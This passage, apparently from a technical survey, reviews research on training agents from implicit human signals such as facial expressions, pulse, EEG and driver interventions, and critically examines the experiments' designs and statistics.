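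OpenFace, an open-source program, measured the viewers' facial muscle movements and head positions 30 times a second. Because a nod is a repeated movement, the researchers also computed how fast the head was moving back and forth. The network took in a short window of these measurements around each pickup or collision and gave a probability for each possible reward (+6, −1 and −5).

To choose the window, two of the researchers marked every smile, pout, frown, raised eyebrow, nod, head shake and eye-roll in the videos without seeing the game. Reactions clustered between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it, and frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after. The researchers then tried many windows within that range. The best one began at the event, so expressions of anticipation evidently didn't help the network enough to be worth including.

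People tended to frown after bad events and nod after good ones. They smiled often, but not particularly after either kind of event, which undermines the earlier practice of counting smiles as praise. People also smile when amused or frustrated, and seeing a bus hit a parked car could well prompt either reaction. Individual gestures didn't clearly distinguish the $1 losses from the $5 losses.

### From predicted rewards to a ranking

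A single reading of a face is weak evidence, so the method combines many readings. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and at the start each has a probability of 1/6. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the bus hits a roadblock and the network gives −5 a probability of 50%, −1 a probability of 30% and +6 a probability of 20%. The two assignments that give roadblocks −5 then rise to 25% each, the two that give them −1 fall to 15% each, and the two that give them +6 fall to 10% each. The method updates these figures in the same way after the next event.

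The researchers scored the resulting rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one and 0 on average for random guesses. With three objects, getting passengers right but swapping the two penalties gives $\tau = 1/3$.

Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching viewers' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. Their scores averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only the highest was clearly better than chance. The network also clearly beat chance ($p = 0.002$) on rounds it hadn't trained on, though it had seen the same people's faces in training. It did badly mostly on the viewers the researchers had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people's faces reveal little.

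In a live test with ten new viewers, the agent updated its probabilities from their reactions as it drove and followed the policy that suited the most likely assignment. Nine of the ten runs earned more than a random policy would, and in seven the most likely assignment at the end was one that leads to the best driving. The probabilities settled firmly in only three runs. Because of the pandemic, the researchers had to test friends at home, without pay or a practice round. The lack of pay probably weakened the reactions, although friends may also be more expressive than strangers.

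Fourteen of the original viewers also watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. This task had no pickups or collisions to match with their reactions, so the researchers used the network trained on Robotaxi to score each whole movement sequence, averaging over its length. Pooled across viewers, the scores ranked eight sequences with $\tau = 0.70$ ($p = 0.034$), which is impressive for a network with no training on the arm. However, rankings from individual viewers varied a good deal, which matters because a robot at home has only one or two people to watch.

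The researchers also tried to predict finer quantities, such as whether each move was the best available, but the network never did better than always predicting the average. They suspect this is because a face hardly changes between one step and the next, while the correct label may flip. EMPATHIC largely avoids this problem by judging only rare, obvious events.

### Sharing one frown among several actions

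In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) addressed the timing problem. They assumed an observer who gives only good-or-bad feedback, with varying delays, often gives none, and eventually leaves. They later added a camera to read the observer's facial expressions, which it sometimes misreads.

Their agent keeps two models apart. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total future reward from the environment after action $a$ in state $s$. $H(s,a)$ estimates the observer's feedback on that action, as in the earlier TAMER system. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

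$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\alpha_q\, Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\, H(s,a)\right]$$

Both weights start at 1, and $\alpha_h$ shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The fading serves the same purpose as in the Georgia Tech experiments.

A reaction $f$, either +1 or −1, trains $H$ on several recent actions at once. If it could be up to two steps late, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{2} \bigl(H(s_{t-i}, a_{t-i}) - f\bigr)^2$$

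In the simulations, 30% of reactions arrived in the same step as the action, 60% one step later and 10% two steps later. Suppose a frown arrives just after the agent has gone north, east and north again. Based on those delays, the latest move should get 0.3 of the blame, the eastward move 0.6 and the first move 0.1. A designer wouldn't know the true delays, so Arakawa and colleagues programmed the agent to treat all three as equally likely. Each move then gets a third of the blame, even though two of them may have been good.

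This does less damage than it might seem to, because the agent only has to compare moves available in the same square. Suppose only one move in a long run is wrong, the observer reacts to every move, and the agent repeats the run many times. With equal thirds, $H$ settles at about 0.33 for the wrong move, 0.40 for the good move before it and 0.53 for the good move after it. With the true delays, it would be 0.08 for the wrong move and 0.52 for both neighbours, which distinguishes the wrong move much more clearly. But if the right move in that square would have scored 1, the wrong move's 0.33 is still well below it, even though it is positive.

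Tests with simulated observers in two grid games supported this. Adding the observers' feedback to the reward sped up learning when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed. An agent that relied on feedback alone did badly when feedback was rare, and stopped improving when the observer left after 30 episodes. The agent with two models kept learning and did best overall.

All these observers were programs that gave positive feedback for any move towards the goal and negative feedback for any other. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) objects that real feedback leans towards praise, depends on how well the agent is currently doing, and changes over time. The programs' feedback had none of these properties. They would also give negative feedback for a necessary detour round a wall, which a person would probably understand.

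In the much smaller camera test, a toy car learned to get through a physical maze while a person watched. A classifier scored the person's expressions, with "happy" as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but Arakawa and colleagues report that the car still learned well, citing a video as their evidence. This is plausible, because random flips at that rate shrink the average signal to 70% of its size but don't reverse it. A viewer who smiles at mistakes is a worse problem, because even a perfect classifier would then give the wrong sign every time.

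### A grip selector that watches its user

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) wrote *Face valuing* with artificial limbs in mind. A powered hand may offer several grips, and somebody has to choose the right one for each object. Their experiment took place on a screen, with no artificial hand and no amputee. An agent had to pick a grip as wide as a coloured block and then move forward to grasp it. The researchers asked the only participant, a well-trained user, to be as expressive as possible. The user could also press a button that gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent it back to choose again.

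The researchers compared two agents. One received the identity of the block and the current grip. The other received only the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, and learned from the button presses which expressions tended to come before a penalty. The second agent is unusual because no one had to decide beforehand what a smile meant. It ended up switching grips until the user looked pleased, and only then moved forward. In a test with 15 new blocks, it needed an average of 137 button presses, compared with 624 for the first agent.

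The comparison favors the face-reading agent, because an agent can infer nothing from the identity of a block it has never encountered, but could have inferred a lot from the block's width. With only two grips, the agent without a camera did better. The face-reading agent also never learned which grip suits which block, so its user would have to supply an expression for every grasp. An expression made on request is explicit advice. It could still be useful to an amputee whose remaining hand is busy, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn from expressions people make spontaneously.

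*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a simpler method, in which a TAMER agent treats each facial expression as an immediate reward instead of a forecast of later reward. According to Cui and colleagues, the researchers in this study too asked participants to teach with their expressions.

### How well machines recognise reactions now

Recent work has mostly tried to detect robot errors rather than learn from them, and the results for unfamiliar faces are poor. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched videos of robots and humans failing, mixed with videos in which nothing went wrong. On people it hadn't trained on, a model using OpenFace features from an ordinary camera was right 60.6% of the time, and one using a camera worn round the neck was right 65.8% of the time. About 58% of the footage showed neutral reactions, so always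 answering "no error" would have been almost as accurate as the first model.

Training on 5% of each person's own recording, about 15 seconds, raised accuracy to 78.8% with the ordinary camera and 84.7% with the neck camera. However, the researchers drew those seconds at random from the same videos they tested on. A model might therefore have partly learned how someone looked during a particular video, which is easier than recognising that person's reaction to a new error.

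Results were similar for new faces in a public competition. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) supplied webcam videos of 45 people watching failures and ordinary scenes. The baseline network had a balanced accuracy of 50.4% on nine people who were not in its training data, where guessing gives 50%. The baseline's AUC was 0.564 on a second task, which was to tell from a face whether the viewer expected a scene to end badly. Three teams submitted working models, and each beat a baseline on at least one task.

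Reactions become more useful when the robot can check what they mean. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) had 28 people build and pack things with a robot arm. For half of them, the robot monitored facial movements and remarks. If it detected a possible reaction while moving or within three seconds afterwards, it paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" The other half had to report errors themselves.

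In the building task, the robot took an average of 7.7 seconds to detect errors from reactions and 9.8 seconds from spoken reports. It found every error that the participants noticed, but only 38.5% of them through reactions, and many of those reactions were remarks rather than facial expressions. In the packing task, it found 53.8% through reactions, mostly facial ones, but was not significantly faster than with spoken reports. The question screens out false alarms, which participants seem not to have minded. It also reintroduces explicit advice, so a patient who can't answer would lose much of the benefit.

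### Reactions outside the laboratory

People in these experiments were watching closely, often with little else to do. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for three weeks and recorded 49 customers and 43 errors. People reacted to all but one of the errors, though the reactions counted include talking, leaning in and helping the robot by hand. They smiled at 60% of errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of visits. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a visit lasted over five minutes and a reaction only seconds. Still, a smile is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. Grimaces were much more informative because they appeared only after errors, but they followed just 21% of them.

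Reactions also came much later than in the grid games. Customers took an average of 18.8 seconds to react after an error first became visible, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. Some very late reactions probably raise the average, but a window of three or four seconds would miss them, and a wider window would include many actions that did not cause the reaction. Customers used their phones in 38% of visits, which delayed reactions and hid faces.

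Every customer in a group reacted to errors, but not every lone customer did, and groups spoke about 69 sentences per visit, compared with 3 for people on their own. This is discouraging for driving, because many people travel alone and may be concentrating on the road. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), a collection of reactions to failure videos, includes participants who never reacted and others whose faces changed before a predictable failure happened.

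The meaning of a reaction can also change during training. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) made a robotic hospital supply trolley fail repeatedly in front of 41 people and found that confusion turned to frustration as the failures continued. An untrained agent fails often, so a network trained only on people's first reactions may misread later ones. Expressions also vary between cultures, and Cui and colleagues warn that their network may work worse for groups that were rare in its training data.

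Their students' facial expressions are a poor guide to those of many rehabilitation patients. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, and a stroke can weaken one side of the face. A network trained on healthy people's faces could misclassify the resulting stillness as indifference or even contentment. Training it on the patient's own reactions might help if the face still moves in a consistent way, but someone would first have to show the patient a series of errors and record exactly when each one happened.

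## The driver's pulse and brain responses as rewards for a simulated car

When people sense danger, their heart speeds up, their palms sweat, and blood moves away from their fingers, even if their face shows nothing. Two research teams recorded responses like these from people driving in a simulator, one using the pulse and the other EEG. Each team then trained a network to predict the response from the scene in front of the car, and used the predictions as part of a learning agent's reward. The agent could then train for as long as it needed without anyone wearing a sensor.

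### Predicting the pulse from the view ahead

When a person is startled or anxious, the sympathetic nervous system, which drives the "fight or flight" response, diverts blood from the hands and feet to the vital organs and working muscles. An optical sensor on a fingertip can detect this because each heartbeat then produces a smaller wave in the sensor's signal. *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used the height of this wave as a measure of calm.

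The study had four participants, who had all been driving for at least seven years. Each wore a pulse sensor on the index finger of the non-dominant hand and spent about 20 minutes looking for the exit of a virtual maze of walls and ramps. Afterwards, two rated the task as "a lot" stressful and two as "a little". The researchers rescaled each person's pulse heights to run from 0 to 1 and matched them to video frames of what the driver saw, about 100,000 in total. They then trained an eight-layer convolutional network, a type suited to images, to predict pulse height from small greyscale copies of the frames.

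In one recording, a driver turned sharply to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall, and the driver's pulse wave began to shrink before the collision. The method's main attraction is that a pulse response can come before a mistake, whereas an error-related potential follows one. The agent can therefore get a low reward for the approach as well as for the crash.

The network's accuracy is harder to judge. McDuff and Kapoor trained it on the first three quarters of each recording and tested it on the rest. Its typical error (the root mean square) was between 0.10 and 0.19 for the individual drivers, and random guesses did worse by 0.21 on average. Random guesses are easy to beat, though. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the paper doesn't specify, their mean squared error is that of always answering 0.5 plus 1/12, the variance of the guesses. The random guesses for the first driver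 had an error of 0.339, so always answering 0.5 would have given

$$\sqrt{0.339^2 - 1/12} \approx 0.18$$

The network's error for this driver was 0.189, which is slightly worse. For the second driver, the same calculation gives 0.23, and the network did much better, at 0.10. But the driving results in the paper come from the first driver's network, although McDuff and Kapoor report similar results with the other networks. A network with a large average error can still rank scenes sensibly, and the example frames do show lower predictions near walls and in tight turns. Still, we have to judge this network by how well the agents drove.

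### Trading progress against calm

The agent's reward was a weighted average:

$$\hat{r} = \lambda r + (1 - \lambda)\tilde{r}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $\tilde{r}$ is the predicted pulse height, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks. In the first, $r$ was the car's speed, and in the second it was the car's distance from the starting point. In the third, the agent received 10 for reaching a goal and no task reward before that. In all three, a collision ended the run and gave a task reward of −10.

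Suppose the agent can steer through a narrow gap, take a wide but slower corridor, or hardly move at all. With made-up rewards for a single step, the combined reward depends on $\lambda$ like this:

| Choice | Task reward | Predicted calm | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.25 | Total, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 1.0 | 0.2 | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Wide corridor | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.80 |
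| Hardly moving | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.70 | **0.90** |

With $\lambda = 1$ the agent ignores the pulse and heads for the gap, and it has to crash many times before it learns to avoid collisions. With $\lambda = 0$ it gets no reward for driving anywhere. Predicted calm is never negative, so the car keeps adding to its total reward until it crashes, and the best policy is to find a calm spot and stay there. McDuff and Kapoor observed similar behavior at low values of $\lambda$, where the car soon learned to avoid collisions but moved very little.

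Values in the middle of the range, such as 0.25, gave the best combination of fast learning and good task performance. With these values, the agent still has a reason to move and also gets information at every step. That information matters most in the third task, where the task reward is zero until the car reaches the goal or crashes. The best $\lambda$ differed between the three tasks, and it also depends on the units of the task reward. If speed were measured in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the speed term would be 3.6 times as large and the best $\lambda$ would be smaller.

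McDuff and Kapoor also tried reducing the pulse's weight over training, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/N$ in episode $N$. Predicted calm makes up the whole reward in the first episode, and its weight falls to one half in the second and one tenth by the tenth. In the speed task, cars trained this way lasted longer before crashing than cars trained with a constant 0.25. So the pulse seems to help most early in training, when the agent has learned almost nothing. The human feedback in the grid games was faded out for the same reason.

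The time before a crash is an imperfect measure of safety because a car can extend it by driving slowly. In the distance task, this time didn't increase with training because the cars travelled further but also faster.

### Pulse against distance to the wall

A network trained on a maze might learn only that walls are stressful, in which case a distance sensor could replace it without any human data. To test this, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a hand-written reward, $1 - e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. In the speed task with $\lambda = 0.25$, the agent trained on the predicted pulse earned more task reward and lasted longer than the agent trained on the distance reward.

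The hand-written reward is a useful control because it is also positive at every step, so a bonus for staying alive can't fully explain the result. But it is a weak baseline. It rises from 0 at the wall to 0.63 at a distance of one unit and 0.95 at three, and is nearly flat beyond that. If the units are metres, a fast car would get very little warning. The researchers also used the weight that had worked best for the pulse, 0.25, and ran the comparison on only one of the three tasks.

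They suggest that the network captured more of the context, such as the danger of rolling the car in a fast turn. That is possible, but the network received only camera images, which show speed poorly if at all. A fairer comparison would have used a safety reward that combined distance with speed, as collision warning systems do. The experiment shows that a reward based on predicted pulse can work better than one crude safety reward in one maze.

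### Penalising scenes that provoke a brain response

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, by Zhuang and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney, applies the same plan to EEG, with more people and a more realistic simulator. The researchers recruited 32 people but excluded 12 because the virtual-reality headset made them sick or they didn't engage enough with the task. The remaining 20 drove with a steering wheel and pedals while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity.

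In the main scenario, participants followed another car at up to 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The researchers told them a third car was close behind, which discouraged them from hanging back. The lead car braked without warning every 4 to 7 seconds. In comparison sessions, an automated system worked the pedals and the participants only steered.

The researchers looked for the P3 (also called the P300), a positive peak 300 to 500 milliseconds after an unexpected or demanding event. It was substantially larger when people had to brake than when the automation braked for them. The researchers labelled each braking event "high" if the smoothed signal varied by more than 1.7 microvolts from peak to trough, and "low" otherwise. They chose this threshold partly because it split the events in half, so a "low" event may still include a response, but a weaker one than usual.

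A small convolutional network learned to predict the label from a short sequence of segmented images, in which each pixel records only the type of object, such as "road" or "car". It was right 82% of the time in cross-validation, compared with 50% for guessing. Three larger standard networks did almost as well, at 79 to 81%, but ran at less than half the speed.

The agent controlled only the accelerator and brake. With the constants filled in, its reward at each step was

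$$r_t = -r_{cog}(s_t) - 100\,[\text{collision}] - \omega\,[\text{speed} < 0.2\text{ m/s}] + \delta\, r_{gap}(s_t)$$

where $r_{cog}$ is the predicted probability of a high brain response and each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. The last term rewards a good following distance, measured in seconds, and $\omega$ and $\delta$ are weights. The penalty for standing still discourages the motionless driving that McDuff and Kapoor saw at $\lambda = 0$.

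Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 when the car is too close to the one in front and 0.2 when it keeps a comfortable gap. Over 40 steps, the brain term subtracts 36 from the tailgating agent's reward and 8 from the careful one's, which favors dropping back even before the agent has ever crashed. However, the agent uses the network outside the conditions it was trained on. The network learned from responses to a braking car, but the agent uses its output at every step, including when nothing is happening.

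### Brain responses against ordinary preferences

Zhuang and colleagues trained each agent in one virtual town and tested it in another. Their second scenario was a left turn across traffic that doesn't give way. The most informative of the five alternatives they tested is a reward model based on explicit preferences. To provide those preferences, three people answered 2,000 questions about which of two short clips showed better driving.

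The table gives each method's driving score out of 100, which combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for collisions. The averages and spreads come from five training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With a safety constraint on collisions | 35 ± 34 | 32 ± 22 |
| With human guidance mixed into its experience | 44 ± 29 | 31 ± 30 |
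| Starting from a copy of human driving | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
| With a reward from explicit preferences | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With a reward from predicted brain responses | **79 ± 31** | **57 ± 10** |

The brain-based agent had the highest average in both scenarios, but its lead over the preference-based agent could easily be due to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations, the lead is 13 points in emergency braking, with a standard error of about 22, and 8 points in left turns, with a standard error of about 13. Both leads are only about 0.6 standard errors, and researchers usually look for at least two. The lead over reinforcement learning alone is much more convincing in emergency braking, at 63 points with a standard error of 16. In left turns it is only 12 points, with a standard error of about 10.

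Even these calculations are tentative, because one reported spread is too large to be a standard deviation. The brain-based agent completed 85 ± 43% of the route in emergency braking. Five numbers between 0 and 100 with an average of 85 can't have a standard deviation above about 34, so either the figure is a mistake or "±" means something else.

It also isn't clear that the brain data took less time to collect. Zhuang and colleagues describe collecting preferences as time-consuming, and theirs took about ten hours. But for the brain data, each participant drove four braking sessions of about six minutes, or eight hours in total for 20 people, not counting the time needed to fit the electrodes or to test the 12 people whose data they couldn't use. The better argument for EEG is that participants could give feedback without interrupting their driving.

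### Surprise, effort and disapproval

The P3 doesn't show that a person disapproves of how a car is driving. In this experiment, the participants were doing the driving and responding to what another car did. Their P3 was larger when they had to brake, which suggests that it partly measured effort. The lead car also braked every few seconds, so only the timing was a surprise.

A measure of surprise or effort can still be useful as a penalty. An agent that avoids scenes where a human would have to react suddenly will leave more space, which is sensible behind an erratic driver. But the penalty could also mislead the agent, because a perfectly executed emergency stop for a child in the road would surely provoke a P3, and so might a difficult but necessary merge. Zhuang and colleagues present their method as a way to align driving with human expectations, but they tested only whether it helped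 the agent finish its route without collisions.

They also don't report the most important control experiment, which is training the same network on labels that don't come from the brain. For example, they could have labelled a scene "high" whenever the time to collision (the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed) was below two seconds. The simulator provides this number, and their agent already learned to predict it as a side task. They could also have used the moment each participant touched the brake, which the pedals had recorded.

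My guess can't replace that experiment, but there are reasons to expect such a network to do about as well. EEG from a single event is noisy, so 82% accuracy from simplified images suggests that the images contain an obvious cue, probably how fast the lead car is growing in the driver's view. If so, the EEG was mostly an indirect way of labelling closeness. It may have added something, such as which situations feel dangerous to people even when the measurements suggest they are safe, but that is hard to tell from one scenario with a braking car.

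Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their network works only for the scenario it was trained on. Being able to do without sensors later is therefore less useful in practice, because each new kind of hazard would require new recordings. Neither they nor McDuff and Kapoor report having people ride in the trained car, which would have directly tested whether it kept them calmer.

### Earlier and live experiments with brain signals

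In *Towards personalized human AI interaction*, Shih, Jangraw and colleagues (2017) used EEG, pupil size and gaze to reward a simulated car. They also extended the decoded brain signals to things the participants had never looked at. Nine years later, Zhuang and colleagues wrote that they believe they were the first to use EEG-based reward modelling for autonomous driving. Their claim holds in a narrow sense, because the 2017 study didn't train a network to predict brain activity from road scenes.

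They wanted the car to slow down near objects that interested the passenger. The signals came from an earlier experiment, in which people travelled through virtual streets and counted objects of a given category, such as grand pianos. For each object, a classifier combined the person's EEG from the first second after they looked at it, how much their pupils widened, and how long they looked. A second program compared the images of the objects, removed any the classifier had selected that didn't resemble its other selections, and added similar ones from the rest of the collection.

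The car then learned to follow another vehicle past these objects. At each step it earned 1 for keeping a safe distance, 3 for having an object labelled "interesting" in view, and −1 for having any other object in view. The labels contained mistakes at the rate measured for each participant. If the system recognised a share $p$ of the interesting objects and wrongly picked out a share $q$ of the others, the average rewards were

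$$\text{interesting: } 3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1, \qquad \text{other: } 3q - (1-q) = 4q - 1$$

For the first participant, $p$ was 0.83 and $q$ was 0.01, so the reward was about 2.3 for an interesting object and about −0.95 for any other. These rewards encouraged the car to linger near interesting objects and hurry past the rest. For the second participant, the system labelled nearly everything interesting, with $p$ at 0.98 and $q$ at 0.95. The two rewards were 2.9 and 2.8, so the car could learn almost nothing from them about which objects were interesting.

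The results match this arithmetic. The car learned the preference for eight of the ten participants, and on average it kept interesting objects in view about 20% longer than others. It failed for the other two, whose signals the system couldn't separate, and showed no clear preference when the researchers substituted random labels.

This control shows that the labels mattered, which Zhuang and colleagues do not establish for their EEG. However, the task was easy because the car's map already marked interesting and uninteresting objects with different brightness, so the car only had to learn which brightness earned a reward. The researchers also assigned the participants' interest by asking them to count pianos. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the loop was not closed, since nobody rode in the car while it learned.

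Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles Integrating Passenger Physiological States by fNIRS*, fed passengers' brain responses back into the control of a simulated car. Ten people watched the car learn to handle a braking vehicle, a vehicle cutting in and a crossing pedestrian, while a headset measured blood oxygen in the brain with infrared light. When a model classified the passenger as sensing a risk, control switched from the learning agent to a standard formula that sets a safe acceleration from the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead. The agent also learned to imitate the formula.

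The agent trained with the passenger's signal learned faster than one trained without it, and drove more safely and comfortably. Some of the improvement presumably came from the formula itself, because an agent that can copy a competent driver has an advantage whatever triggers the copying. The blood signal lags behind the brain activity that causes it. Zhang and colleagues concede that this delay makes the signal poorly suited to preventing an accident in progress, and they use it to discourage reckless experiments during training. To calibrate the classifier, each participant first pressed a key whenever a scene felt risky, so the method still depends on explicit advice at the beginning. In an earlier data release, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe combining the same kind of signal with a risk score computed from the traffic, which could partly compensate for a passenger who isn't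 paying attention.

### Decoding passengers' sense of danger

Most of this work treats the person as a driver, but people in highly automated cars will mostly be passengers. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles*, recorded EEG from 15 people watching traffic videos in a simulator and could use the data from 11. Each person came on four days and watched about four hours of video with some 400 events, including pedestrians who stepped into the road and others who stayed on the pavement.

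The most striking result is the decoder's balanced accuracy of 95.3% in detecting "risk" from brain signals recorded 2.0 to 0.5 seconds before an event. This task was easier than predicting whether a road user was about to do something dangerous, because the "risky" class included the pedestrians who never stepped out, and the "safe" class came from quiet stretches at least five seconds before any event. The decoder therefore only had to tell whether the passenger was approaching another road user, which a car's own sensors can detect.

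In a second test, the decoder did separate dangerous events from harmless ones, using signals from 0.2 seconds before the event to 1 second after it. Balanced accuracy was 85.0% when the researchers trained and tested the decoder on the same person, and 77.0% when the test recordings came from a different day. On people the decoder had never seen, it was 64.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. A car would therefore need the usual calibration for each passenger, and perhaps regular recalibration.

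The decoder's accuracy also depended on the type of hazard. It reached 88.0% for vehicles cutting in but only 77.8% for events involving a lead vehicle that might brake, for which the P300 tended to be weaker or later. Yang and colleagues suggest that these events have no clear starting point, and that some passengers don't mind short following distances. Zhuang and colleagues also used a braking lead car, but their participants had to brake, which may have made the response stronger. A reward based on drivers' responses may therefore not transfer well to passengers. Yang and colleagues propose using passengers' signals to help train automated cars, but they didn't connect the decoder to a car.

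### Heart rate, trust and discomfort

Few research groups have trained a car on bodily signals, but many have measured these signals in people using automated cars. According to *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, these studies have mainly used gaze and measures such as heart rate variability, breathing, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Their results help to show how much information a reward based on such signals could carry.

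Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people two videos of real automated rides. In one the car drove flawlessly, and in the other it failed to get through a construction zone. Average heart rate was higher during the failure, but skin conductance showed no significant difference. The car's performance accounted for about 55% of the relevant variation in how risky people said the ride was, but only 8% in their heart rate. With just one video of each kind, even that 8% might reflect some other difference between the videos.

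The ratings also suggest that stress is only part of what people dislike about a bad ride. Lost confidence accounted for about 47% of the failure's effect on trust, and anxiety for about 18%. A car that learned only from signs of fear could overlook passengers who stay calm but lose confidence in it.

Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, tried to predict people's trust in automated driving from their heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. People in a driving simulator rated their trust every 25 seconds, and a model predicted whether each rating was high or low. The researchers reported an F1 score of 89.1%, which combines the share of high ratings the model found with the share of its "high" predictions that were correct. But 78% of the ratings were high, so always predicting "high"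 would have scored 87.8%. When the researchers used equal numbers of high and low ratings, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is still useful information, and some of it came from easily observed behaviour. People who trusted the car less looked at the road more often. Turning this information into a reward would be difficult, however, because 25 seconds can cover several manoeuvres, the same problem as with a single rating for a whole trip.

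## Interventions by a supervising driver during training

A person supervising a self-driving car can show disapproval by taking the wheel, which requires no electrodes or camera. The moment of the takeover shows the learner that something had gone wrong, and the steering that follows shows how to correct it. Because the supervisor did not intervene earlier, the driving before the takeover shows what they were willing to tolerate.

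The supervisors in these experiments knew that they were training a machine. Drivers of production cars leave similar records without meaning to teach anything.

### Turning non-intervention into a constraint

Earlier methods mostly learned from the corrective steering alone. HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the supervisor decides when to take over, trains on the supervisor's actions and discards the rest of the drive. In Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), Spencer and colleagues also learn from the rest. They assume that the supervisor considers some combinations of state and action good enough. The supervisor leaves the car alone while it stays within that set, even if they would have driven differently, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

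EIL learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, and the car always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each part of a drive puts a different constraint on these costs:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{left alone:} \quad & Q(s,a) \le B \\
\text{just before a takeover:} \quad & Q(s,a) > B \\
\text{supervisor driving:} \quad & Q(s,a) < Q(s,a') \ \text{ for every other action } a'
\end{aligned}$$

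The researchers set $B$, an arbitrary dividing line, to 0. The car can still find a better action than the one it took, because the first constraint doesn't require that action to have been the best available.

Training turns the constraints into a loss:

$$L = \sum_{\text{good}} \max(0,\, Q - B) + \sum_{\text{bad}} \max(0,\, B - Q) + \lambda \sum_{\text{supervisor}} \sum_{a'} \max\bigl(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\bigr)$$

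Each term is zero when its constraint holds and grows in proportion to the violation. The weight $\lambda$, here 1, balances the supervisor's steering against the other two kinds of evidence. After every drive, the program refits $Q$ to all the data so far. The loss is also zero if $Q$ always equals $B$, which would teach the car nothing, but requiring a small margin would prevent this. Strictly speaking, EIL is a form of imitation learning, because $Q$ doesn't add up rewards over time.

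Supervisors intervene late, so the designer has to choose how much of the driving before a takeover to mark as bad. The marked stretch should include the original mistake, which would otherwise count as good enough, but not the harmless driving before it. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps, about three metres of travel. Their car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been on a bad course for about that long, and the supervisor's reaction time was much shorter than that. If a supervisor reacts more slowly, more steps might need to be marked.

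### A lane drift in five steps

Here is a made-up example. On a gentle left-hand bend, a car can either hold its wheel still or steer left, which leaves it half a metre further left than holding would. Its cost function is

$$Q = w_d\, d + w_c\, c - 1$$

where $d$ is its distance from the lane centre in metres after the step, and $c$ is 1 if it steers and 0 if it doesn't. Both weights start at 1. Steering then always costs more than it saves, so the car holds the wheel and drifts outwards. After four steps the supervisor takes over and steers left. The program marks the two steps before the takeover as bad.

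| Step | Distance $d$ | Action | Constraint | Cost before | Loss | Cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | Car holds | $Q \le 0$ | −0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 m | Car holds | $Q \le 0$ | −0.6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 m | Car holds | $Q > 0$ | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 m | Car holds | $Q > 0$ | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 m (1.6 m if held) | Supervisor steers | Steering costs less than holding | 1.1 against 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 against 2.2 |

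The total loss is 0.8. Changing the weights to $w_d = 2$ and $w_c = 0.5$ satisfies all five constraints and reduces the loss to zero. On the next drive, the car holds the wheel at step 1. At step 2, steering now has a cost of −0.3 and holding has a cost of −0.2, so the car steers and corrects the drift three steps before the supervisor did. The supervisor's steering at step 5 still has a cost above zero, which is fine because it only has to be the best move from a bad position.

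### One supervisor and a tenth-scale car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right-hand corner. The car chose among 64 preset paths by scoring each one on a weighted sum of a few features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A human expert supervised the car and tried to intervene as consistently as possible.

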